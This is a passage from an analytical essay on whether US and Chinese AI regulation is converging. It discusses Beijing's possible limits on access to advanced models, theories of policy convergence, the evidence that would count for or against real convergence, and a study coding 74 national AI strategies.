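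The United States may since have influenced China in turn. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) interpreted this as China wanting a similar function after watching Washington take control of who could use dangerous models. MacCarthy expected China to require its most capable models to be closed. The October draft didn't go that far, since it would license new open releases automatically.

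Each government may be imitating the other's controls because it fears the other's models. This has no obvious place in Holzinger and Knill's list of causes of convergence, which came out of a project on environmental policy, where governments compete for business or learn from one another. Emulation comes closest, but here the governments would be acting more from rivalry than from a wish to conform. Their controls could quickly become more alike and still make a joint agreement less likely, because each side would be building its controls as a defense against the other.

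### What would count against each view

The case for real convergence would be weaker if the next revision of the registration standard again left out weapons and loss of control, or if a Chinese company published the weights of a model that its own tests had rated unacceptable and faced no consequences. If an AI agent from one country broke into a system in the other and neither government used the incident channel, that would suggest the September agreement had little practical effect.

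There would be strong evidence against the view that convergence is only verbal if the CAC refused to register a chatbot because it could help make a pathogen, or if the Commerce Ministry withheld a licence for an open release on safety grounds. A published requirement for outside testing of dangerous abilities would be almost as strong. None of this has happened publicly, but the cyber decisions of 2026 already count against the claim that the shared vocabulary has no practical effect at all.

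Claims about borrowing need different evidence, such as drafting notes or interviews, which could show that officials worked from a foreign text or that they had settled on a rule before reading one. Chinese ministries seldom publish such material, so the question of borrowing may take the longest to settle.

Even good answers about these cases wouldn't settle whether countries in general are converging, because the cases compare only one country with a handful of proposals and a few foreign laws. The Chinese measures were also chosen because they resemble Western proposals, so resemblances are to be expected. This selection leaves out Chinese rules that no Western proposal includes, except where they are part of a familiar measure, such as the requirement that chatbots not refuse certain questions about China's political system.

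A wider sample avoids some of this. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) coded the goals, approaches and principles in 74 national strategies. Of these, 71 supported AI research and 68 supported ethical use, but the strategies still differed on human rights, public participation and human-centred principles such as diversity. The paper calls this kind of pattern "divergence within convergence", in which governments adopt the same general language but choose different ways to act on it. China's use of familiar names for unfamiliar functions may therefore be fairly ordinary.

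National strategies are mostly statements of intent, however, so even this sample can't show whether binding rules are becoming more alike. A proper test would take the AI rules in force in many countries at two dates, hide their titles, and have people score what each rule requires, of whom and at what stage. If the scores moved closer together, that would show that the rules had converged in function, but not whether the governments had learned from each other or responded independently to the same pressures.
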